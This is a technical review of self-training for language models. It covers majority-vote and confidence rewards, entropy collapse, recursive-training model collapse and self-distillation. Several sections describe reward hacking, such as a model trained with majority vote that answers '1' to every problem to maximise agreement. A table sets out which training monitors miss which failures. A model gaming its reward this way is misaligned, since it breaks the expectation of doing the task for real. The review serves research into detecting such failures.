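*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of having a model judge its own answers. A model f answers a set of problems with average accuracy J(f), and a verifier scores the answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers after filtering or reweighting by those scores, minus J(f). In self-improvement, the verifier is the same model, prompted to judge the answers.

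If A is correct in the running example, four of the ten rollouts are correct and J is 0.4. If the model approves three of the four A rollouts and two of the other six, accuracy among the approved rollouts is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2. If it approves two of the four and three of the six, accuracy stays at 0.4 and the gap is zero. Majority vote keeps only the A rollouts, so the gap is +0.6 if A is correct and −0.3 if B is correct.

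Song and colleagues give three conditions for improvement. The gap must be positive, the model's answers must vary in quality, since filtering identical answers has no effect, and training must closely reproduce the filtered distribution. If training loses at most ε of accuracy, the new model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

Song and colleagues tested base models from three developers, and the results varied sharply by task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own judgements added less than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same filtering raised the model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing there, although checking a finished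 grid is far easier than filling one in. Filtering therefore helps on an easily checked task only if the model can do the checking. Some of the smallest models also gained nothing in maths with nearly all the judging prompts.

Repeating the procedure brought diminishing returns. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, as one would expect if training concentrates probability on fewer answers. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap because fine-tuning also taught them the required answer format.

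### The update under majority vote

He and colleagues work out what sharpening does to a single problem when the reward is majority vote. Let p be the probability that the current model gives the majority answer, and let q be that probability after an update. With a KL penalty of strength β towards the current model, the best update maximises

q − β [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The leading q is the expected reward and the bracket is the KL divergence. Only the total probability of the majority answer appears, because shifting probability among rollouts with the same reward would add to the penalty and gain nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

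q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

Each full update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Solving for q, and writing it as p′, gives the form in the paper:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose that e^(1/β) is 2, that A starts at 0.40 and B at 0.35, and that the other answers share the remaining 0.25.

| Updates | A | B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
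| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If A is correct, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 91% without new information. If B is correct, accuracy falls from 35% to 5%. The calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the correct answer.

A theorem by He et al. extends this to many rounds. If the same answer wins every vote and p rises in every round, then p approaches 1 geometrically, with 1 − p shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, and the lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their original proportions. A single rollout from the final model would then give the same answer as a majority vote over rollouts from the starting model.

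A strict rise in every round is not enough to guarantee this conclusion. The sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875, ... keeps rising but never reaches 0.5. A sequence that does approach 1 may still do so more slowly than geometrically. For example, if 1 − p equals 6/(k + 10) after k rounds, the first three halvings of 1 − p take 10, 20 and 40 rounds.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each actual update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance from p to p′. This is enough for geometric convergence, but near the limit the guaranteed factor per round is about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which equals the stated e^(−1/β) only if every update goes the full distance. With e^(1/β) equal to 2 and η equal to 0.1, the remainder is guaranteed to shrink by about 5% per round instead of 50%.

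The derivation measures the penalty from the current model, so the updates compound. The usual penalty, measured from a fixed starting model, would hold A at 0.57 in the example however long training continued. However, the example's factor of 2 corresponds to a β of about 1.44, far above the values of 0.04 and 0.001 mentioned earlier. At 0.04 the factor is about 72 billion, and one full update would take A from 0.40 almost to 1 with either reference model. The pace of real training therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of updates.

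The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the majority answer stays the same. If a model gives answer A with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.35, a sample of eight rollouts contains more Bs than As about 36% of the time, and the update then favours B. He and colleagues tested the assumption with 1,024 rollouts per step, training on each of four MATH-500 problems separately. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. This confirms the predicted direction when chance has almost no effect on the vote, but the researchers' ordinary runs used only eight rollouts.

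He and colleagues offer a proof sketch for other intrinsic rewards that are higher for responses to which the model gives a higher probability. Each update then strengthens the preference that produced it. Self-certainty does not strictly fit, because a more probable response can have a lower self-certainty, but they argue that it still pushes the model towards concentrated distributions.

### Training on one problem at a time

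To see whether training corrects errors or only reinforces preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight rollouts each. The reward was average log-probability per token, so this tested sharpening in general, not the majority-vote theorem. They tracked whether the greedy answer was correct.

The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. Two of the three changes were from wrong to right. In both, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, much as in the example with tokens *a* and *b*. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect.

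The researchers then chose six problems on which the best-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, trained a separate model on each, and tested it on two problems it had not seen. In these runs, the answers to both test problems went from wrong to right, even though training was reinforcing an error. The model had also corrected its answers to these two problems in the earlier experiment, so its confidence already favored the correct answers. Sharpening can therefore carry over from one problem to another, but a test on two hand-picked problems can't show how often this helps.

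A larger test had a similar outcome. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After about 100 steps of training, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen, although none of the majority-vote pseudo-labels was correct.

### Passing the starting model's majority vote

If every problem evolved separately, as in the theorem, training would end with an accuracy of 1 on problems where the starting majority was right and 0 on the rest. Final pass@1 would equal the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, and majority-vote accuracy would not change during training. But the models that Zuo and colleagues trained passed that limit, and in their run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, maj@16 rose along with average accuracy, so some wrong majorities must have become right. They explain this by saying that better models produce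 better pseudo-labels, which describes the process but doesn't explain how a majority changes when the reward favours the answer already in the lead.

Some of the changes can be due to chance, since the model's less likely answer sometimes wins a close vote. Others may come from better formatting, because a correct solution isn't counted in the vote if its final answer can't be read. The most general explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others.

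*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Nearly all of the change comes from other problems in the batch. A wrong pseudo-label therefore does serious harm only if its error points in the same direction as the errors on other problems, because unrelated errors largely cancel. If each problem contributed a shared useful component and a random error of equal size, averaging over 100 problems would cut the error to about a tenth of the useful part.

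The same paper's measurements on five models fit this account. The errors from majority vote were no more aligned across problems than those from random rewards. After correction for noise, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. This helps explain how training on mostly wrong labels can still improve a model. However, the match holds for single updates at the checkpoints examined. Over a whole run, training with correct answers still ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on held-out problems.

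Shared parameters can also spread harm. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as one that favours a particular format or value, receives the majority-vote signal from every problem at once, while a parameter specific to one problem receives only that problem's share. The paper also describes a protective effect, in which sharpening itself generalises across problems, so the number of training problems alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

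He et al. saw an extreme case of the harm when they sampled rollouts for 1,024 problems only once, used majority votes over those rollouts to set rewards that stayed fixed, and made 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts for each training problem. But accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero, which a theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain.

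## Four different failures called collapse

The last run ended with the highest possible reward and zero accuracy, which is only one of the outcomes that papers on self-training call collapse. The word has four main meanings:

- entropy collapse, in which the model loses nearly all variety in its choice of the next token;
- reward hacking, in which the self-assigned reward rises while accuracy falls;
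- answer collapse, in which the model gives nearly the same final answer whatever the problem;
- degenerate form, in which responses become very short, repetitive or unreadable.

These failures can occur together or separately, and they need different measurements. A fifth use of "collapse" refers to recursive-training collapse, often called "model collapse", which is the loss of rare content and of quality when developers train models on text from earlier models. Shafayat and colleagues leave open how far findings about it apply to reinforcement learning, where the model does not simply imitate its own text.

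### Entropy collapse

The usual measure is average next-token entropy, which needs no correct answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked it while training 11 base models on maths and programming, with no KL penalty and no bonus for entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A curve with two fitted constants described the relation:

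R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on validation problems and H is entropy. Accuracy can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.9, a fall in entropy from 1 to 0.5 would raise accuracy from about 8% to 41%. The remaining 0.5 would raise it to 60%, and the model would then have no entropy left to trade. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

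All these runs used rewards based on correct answers or program tests. The curve can't hold for self-training in general, because it always pairs lower entropy with higher accuracy, and a model that trains on a wrong majority answer loses both. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, since researchers who used other models or data saw different patterns.

Their explanation for the fall in entropy uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If an update changes the logit of each token v by a small amount Δz(v), then

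ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(v), Δz(v)),

where the covariance weights each token by its probability p(v). Suppose that two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the logit of the likelier token by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.022, and raising the other logit by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the likely choices are also the ones with high advantages. In the experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout training, and it was larger on easier problems, where the model was more often right.

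Majority vote favours the most common answer, so it lowers the entropy of final answers whether or not that answer is right. He et al. found that entropy fell faster in training with majority vote than in training with correct answers.

Rewards for confidence reduce entropy even more directly. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this holds for rewards based on token entropy, average log-probability and self-certainty. For self-certainty, a small step along the gradient changes each logit in proportion to p(v) − 1/|V|, which raises the logits of tokens with probability above 1/|V| and lowers those of less likely tokens. Each such step lowers entropy, even though a more spread-out distribution can have higher self-certainty than a less spread-out one, as in the earlier four-token example.

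Later research supports the covariance formula better than the link between entropy and accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six variants of reinforcement learning, all of which used correct answers. The variants' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 36% to 71%. But the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints.

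*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) seems to contradict that success, since it found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy change. The results probably differ because the researchers measured different things. Yu and colleagues used the actual changes in logits, which mainly tests whether the approximation is accurate. The 2025 analysis used advantages as a stand-in for those changes, but practical optimisers don't update logits in the simple way the theory assumes.

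*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalizes the curve fitted by Cui and colleagues. In Liu's model, training shifts probability among solution strategies, and the gap between current and best accuracy is proportional to exp(H/κ), where H is the entropy over strategies. The constant κ is larger when fewer strategies are close to the best one, and the curve of Cui and colleagues is the case κ = 1. Entropy can also rise before it falls if the best strategies start out rare. However, training software does not normally record entropy over strategies.

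Entropy can fall because of clipping as well as the reward. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, while clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. Two runs with the same reward can therefore have quite different entropy curves if they clip differently.

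### When lower entropy is success

Suppose the ten rollouts in the running example are ten different solutions, each with probability 0.1. Their entropy is log 10, or about 2.30. If training moves all the probability to the four solutions that end in A, and keeps those four equally likely, entropy falls to log 4, or about 1.39, whether A or B is correct. If A is correct, accuracy rises from 40% to 100% and the model keeps every correct solution, but if B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

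Yu and colleagues make this ambiguity precise by splitting the entropy of whole responses, H(Y), according to whether the response is correct (R = 1) or not (R = 0):

H(Y) = H(R) + P(R = 1) H(Y | R = 1) + P(R = 0) H(Y | R = 0).

When a model stops making mistakes, the last term disappears, as it should in successful training. Loss in the second term is the harmful kind, but only when the model loses different correct strategies, not just different wordings of one strategy. In the paper's experiments, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models, so removing errors would by itself tend to lower average entropy.

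They also sorted correct solutions by strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. On MATH-500, both GTPO and a variant called EP-GRPO raised the larger model's accuracy to just over 70%, but EP-GRPO kept 96% of the effective number of strategies while GTPO kept 86%. Pass@64 stayed at 94.8% with EP-GRPO and fell to 89.6% with GTPO. The study used one run per setting and one model family, so the link between strategies and pass@64 is suggestive at best.

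Very low entropy can also stop learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of a correct-answer reward as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where g is the number of rollouts per problem and p is the pass rate. For eight rollouts, this is about 0.22 when p is 0.5 but below 0.01 when p is 0.01. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. Methods that preserve some variety can therefore help. Cui and colleagues limited the updates with the largest covariance, and their better method raised average maths scores over GRPO by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library.

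Training can also fail when entropy is high. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often leads to an "entropy explosion", in which the model writes incoherent text. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) defines collapse as the reward falling below half its value within 50 steps and staying there for at least ten. In one set of runs, entropy grew before the collapse. Blocking more of the updates that lowered entropy made the collapse happen sooner, at about step 150.

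### Reward hacking and answer collapse in SRT

Detecting reward hacking requires tracking both the self-assigned reward and accuracy against correct answers during training. The two diverged widely when Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with SRT, their majority-vote method. Accuracy on the held-out competition problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the run trained with correct answers continued to improve gradually.

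The SRT reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the time that accuracy collapsed. Training was therefore still increasing agreement among rollouts, which was its stated objective.

The outputs explain the jump. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1, together with a few unrelated tokens. On a problem about how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the starting model had begun a sensible solution, but the trained model wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. The correct answer is eight. When every rollout ends in 1, every vote is unanimous and every rollout receives the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a policy is optimal under majority vote, and that training is likely to lead to it when agreeing is easier than solving the problems.

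The tokens before the answer were close to random and had very high entropy. The vote counts only the final answer, so the reward does not favour sensible text before it. If a response has 20 tokens with an entropy of 5 followed by five tokens with an entropy of zero, the average entropy per token is 4, although the final answer never varies. A monitor that checks only for falling token entropy would miss this failure.

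Agreement within each problem can't detect answer collapse either. On 100 problems with 100 different answers, a model that solves them all reliably and a model that always answers 1 both have perfect agreement. A developer can tell them apart only by comparing final answers across problems, where the first model's answers have an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6, and the second model's have an entropy of zero. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, only that they vary. High agreement was harmless when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The model settled on a single response for nearly every problem, but its accuracy remained high.

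The decline on DAPO also occurred with a larger and newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base. In a separate reproduction, *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SRT on MATH. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.5% to 79.2% at the best checkpoint and ended at 47.5%, but its final score on LiveCodeBench was 16.1%, up from 9.6% before training. *M-GRPO* reports that the training reward also rose and then crashed, whereas it stayed high in the original SRT decline. A definition of collapse based on a falling reward would therefore cover only the reproduction.

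He and colleagues observed reward hacking more directly by tracking reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward matches the reward they would have received under the correct answer. In their run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and validation accuracy fell. Reward accuracy differs from pseudo-label accuracy because a wrong pseudo-label still gives many wrong rollouts the correct reward of zero. In the running example, where A is the pseudo-label, reward accuracy is 60% if the correct answer is F and 30% if it is B.

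### Five rewards and the form of the text

He and colleagues then trained the same model on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards, after tuning the settings separately for each reward. They measured validation accuracy, pseudo-label accuracy, token entropy and response length.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline, without collapse within one pass over the data |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline, without collapse within one pass over the data |
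| Probability of the whole response | Length collapse: very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetition collapse |
| Negative average token entropy | Repetition collapse |

Length collapse occurs because sequence probability is biased towards short responses. Averaging over tokens can instead reward repetition. For example, if a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.13. The reward improves although the reasoning has not changed. In both cases the model becomes more confident for reasons unrelated to the answer.

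The formula does not fully determine the failure, though. Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty and the two averaged rewards on small Qwen base models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Some of these runs ended with extremely large gradients and a sudden, drastic drop in response length, even though all three rewards divide by length. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a step or a change of direction in the reasoning, also became less frequent.

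Response length, the share of repeated phrases and the share of responses with a readable final answer can reveal these failures without correct answers. These measures are also useful in supervised training, where responses can degenerate too, so degenerate responses are not evidence that a reward was self-assigned. In one run by Yu and colleagues, with correct answers as the reward, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses ran up to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, which left no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

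### Silent collapse

All the failures so far eventually show up in accuracy or in the text. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stage at which validation scores hold steady or improve while variety inside the model shrinks and the model becomes harder to repair. Zhang measures this variety by anchor entropy, which is the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples, and by how much the model's internal representations change from one generation to the next.

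The experiments cover recursive training and image pseudo-labels, not rewards for reasoning. In one, each generation of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on text produced by the previous generation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Generation | Anchor entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
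| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

Up to generation 2, perplexity improved while entropy fell by about a quarter. In five runs with an even simpler dataset of children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value before perplexity reached five times its lowest value. The median gap was two generations. Later checkpoints were also harder to repair with a small amount of real text.

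As an early warning, however, the measure has weaknesses. In the GPT-2 run, entropy crossed the halfway mark only at generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from one generation earlier. The threshold also gave a false alarm when Zhang mixed in 10% real text. Entropy fell below half by generation 2, but perplexity never rose above 34.0 and ended at 29.7, slightly better than at the start. In reinforcement learning, falling entropy alongside improving scores also occurs in ordinary successful training. The closest parallel there is a model that gains accuracy while it loses correct strategies, as GTPO did, and detecting this requires correct answers.

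The table lists what each monitor can detect. No monitor that works without external labels can reliably detect a model whose answers are fluent, varied and wrong.

| Monitor | What it can catch | What it can miss | Needs external labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | Entropy collapse; a sudden rise may indicate random text | Whether the model lost errors or correct solutions | No |
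| Self-assigned reward and KL divergence | A sudden jump like the one in SRT | Gradual reward hacking | No |
| Final answers compared across problems | Answer collapse | Varied but wrong answers | No |
| Length, repetition and readable answers | Degenerate form | Well-written errors | No |
| Entropy on fixed examples | Possible silent collapse | Whether the narrowing is harmful | No |
| Held-out accuracy, compared with the reward | Reward hacking | Loss of variety while accuracy holds | Yes |
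| Accuracy of pseudo-labels or rewards | Reward hacking on the training problems | Loss of variety among correct solutions | Yes |
| pass@k and number of correct strategies | Loss of correct solutions behind stable accuracy | Which part of training caused the loss | Yes |

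## Training on unfiltered text from the model itself

In the simplest self-training loop, developers train a model or its successor on everything the model wrote, without scoring any of it. Any change must then come from how developers sample the text, from random variation in a finite sample, or from the training procedure.

### Recursive-training collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, from a late stage, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Errors build up over generations of models because samples are finite, models can't represent the data exactly, and training procedures are imperfect.

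Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse. Suppose the original data follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and each generation draws n = 100 numbers from the current distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The fitted variance is therefore, on average, (n − 1)/n, or 99%, of the current distribution's variance. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs with high variance raise the average. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the average would take 10,000 generations to fall to 37%.

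Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. After 100 generations the median variance is about 36% of the original, and a few runs with large variances keep the average up. Rare items disappear in a similar way. An item that makes up 0.5% of the data is missing from a sample of 100 about 61% of the time, and a model that fits such a sample exactly will never produce the item again.

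The same researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text to 34. They then trained each generation on its predecessor's continuations of those articles. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points without the original data, but only slightly when each generation also saw a random 10% of it. By generation 9, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text, so the decoding method probably caused some of the narrowing in their output.

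### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these experiments, each generation's text replaces most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that in practice new data are usually added to the old. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. Loss on held-out stories rose in every configuration when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

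Replacing the original stories with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one slowed the damage but did not stop it, so the original stories did more than add to the amount of data. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows the value of a fixed starting dataset, not of human authorship.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a bound for linear regression. If each generation's data replace the earlier data, every generation adds about the same error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the error that generation i adds shrinks like 1/i², so the total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

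A bounded error can still be noticeable. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse model than using real data alone. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation preserved the main differences between faces but lost details such as glasses.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, work out the limits for normal distributions. If generated samples join n original ones, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of its true value. With 100 original samples that is 98%, however many generations follow. Getting all the way back to the true distribution takes fresh real data. Let rₜ be the expected share of real data in batch t, and wₜ the batch's share of all data collected up to then. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

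Σₜ rₜwₜ = ∞.

With batches of equal size, wₜ shrinks like 1/t. Any constant share of real data, even 1%, is then enough, although the estimate of the mean converges more slowly once generated data make up more than half of each batch. A share that shrinks like 1/log t is also enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not.

Experiments with language models broadly agree. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), perplexity on real text kept falling when 10% of each round's data was real. With no real data, perplexity rose steadily and the text lost almost all its variety. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports that, for a small model trained on accumulating data, validation loss rose about 90 times faster per generation at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at 1.

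### Random seeds and the speed of collapse

Theory predicts a slow decline when samples are large, yet some experiments report repeated phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces one cause to vLLM, a program that generates text from language models. When all requests in a batch share one random seed, they receive the same random draws, and keeping the seed fixed repeats those draws in the next generation. Training raises the probability of the tokens selected the first time, so the same draws select them by a wider margin the next time.

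The share of distinct four-word sequences in text from StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every request used the same seed, but stayed at 0.999 when each request used a separate seed. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and three became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, because incoherent text is rarely repetitive. Liu and Han found the fixed-seed pattern in the code of a published collapse study and matching duplicates in its released data, but could not determine how much this had affected its results.

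Researchers can separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training by comparing each generation with a control model that receives the same amount of further training on real text. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), after five generations, the self-trained Pythia-160M had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control, and the larger Gemma-2-2B had 1.46 times that of its own.

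### The OLMo-2 study

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed that studies of collapse and studies of self-improvement had mostly used different setups. The collapse studies usually used small models with plain sampling and measured perplexity. The self-improvement studies used strong models with crafted prompts or filters and measured task scores. Nakamura's team used strong models with plain sampling and measured both perplexity and task scores.

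The researchers started with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family with public pretraining data, after the first of two pretraining stages. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pretraining on them. The prompts were either empty or contained 3 or 64 tokens of real pretraining text. Each cell below shows the average score on six benchmarks, in per cent, followed by perplexity on the original pretraining data.

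| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, empty | 59.9 / 11.04 | 59.5 / 11.34 | 58.9 / 11.65 | 58.6 / 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 / 11.04 | 59.2 / 11.64 | 58.7 / 11.79 | 58.4 / 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 / 11.04 | 59.8 / 11.50 | 59.5 / 11.79 | 59.0 / 12.01 |
| 13B, empty | 65.3 / 9.61 | 64.5 / 9.32 | 64.2 / 9.96 | 63.6 / 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 / 9.61 | 64.6 / 9.64 | 64.0 / 9.86 | 63.1 / 10.07 |
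| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 / 9.61 | 64.0 / 9.63 | 63.9 / 9.88 | 63.6 / 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round of every run. Perplexity improved only once, in the first round of the 13B model with an empty prompt, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it never did. The declines are small for the term "collapse", which the paper uses. After three rounds, the models had lost 0.9 to 2.2 points, and perplexity had risen by 5% to 9%.

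The researchers also tested filtering for one round, using the 7B model with an empty prompt. The model generated three billion tokens, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, so the best filter only returned the model to its starting score. Perplexity on the original data was slightly worse with each filter than without one.

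To check whether the training settings had caused the decline, the team continued pretraining on a billion tokens of real text instead. The 7B model improved to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another. Real text did not raise the 13B model's average either, but its scores of 65.3 and 65.1 were above the 64.5 it reached with its own text. The settings therefore don't explain the whole decline.

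Lower variety did not explain it either, since diversity scores for the synthetic text were not consistently related to task scores. Lower quality is a more likely cause. When GPT-4o compared samples of synthetic and original text as training material, it chose the synthetic sample in 10.8% of cases for the 7B model's first round with an empty prompt, and in 1.4% for the third round.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported successes are due more to human-designed pipelines than to the model's own refinement. Their experiments support the first conclusion for the models and settings they tested. The second is an inference, because they did not test a successful human-designed pipeline and then remove parts of it.

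### Gains from plain self-generated text

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, report gains from an equally simple loop. Base models generated text from only a beginning-of-document token. The researchers trained the models on about 5 million tokens of this text for 40 passes, at a very low learning rate.

Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on several benchmarks. Its gains on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, lasted to the end of training. Training on text sampled at temperature 1.25 raised its GSM8K score sharply at first, but the gain then faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary web and book text did not produce the gains in maths and programming. Llama-3.2-1B, however, improved only on multiple-choice tests, often no more than it did with ordinary text, and became much worse at programming.

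The paper's explanation is that the model that generates the text must be compatible with the student, the model trained on it. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from its own text, then from text by the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with different training, helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often did harm. A Llama student did no better with Qwen text than with its own, so Qwen text was not better for every student. The student's average loss on the text did not predict the outcome either. At temperature 1.25, Qwen2.5-0.5B's loss was 9.10 per token on its own text and 9.01 on Llama's, but only its own text helped.

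Compatibility is still a vague condition for success. Alemohammad and colleagues did not measure whether texts from different sources move the student's parameters in different directions, so a developer can only find out whether a source is compatible by training on it. They suggest that compatible text brings out abilities the student already has, much as sharpening does.

They also found that self-training can remove memorised text. After training at a higher learning rate, Pythia-6.9B reproduced about 34 test passages from its pretraining text, down from about 540, while its score on ARC-Challenge rose by about 2.5 points. This may be the same loss of rare content that Shumailov and colleagues describe as damage, but in a useful form.

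The largest gains come from programming. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution for each of about 10,000 competition problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the solutions. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. All six models improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

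Simple self-distillation trains the model on samples that differ from its ordinary output. The samples for Qwen3-30B-Instruct used temperature 1.6, which makes token probabilities more even, and then a truncation rule that keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities total at least 80%. If one token has probability 0.97 and three unsuitable ones have 0.01 each, only the first survives both steps, with probability 1. If three good tokens have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.27, and three unsuitable ones have 0.01 each, only the good tokens survive, with probabilities of about 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. Training on such samples removes unlikely mistakes but keeps several good tokens available, which fits the large gain in pass@5. Adjusting temperature without training raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct to only 43.5%.

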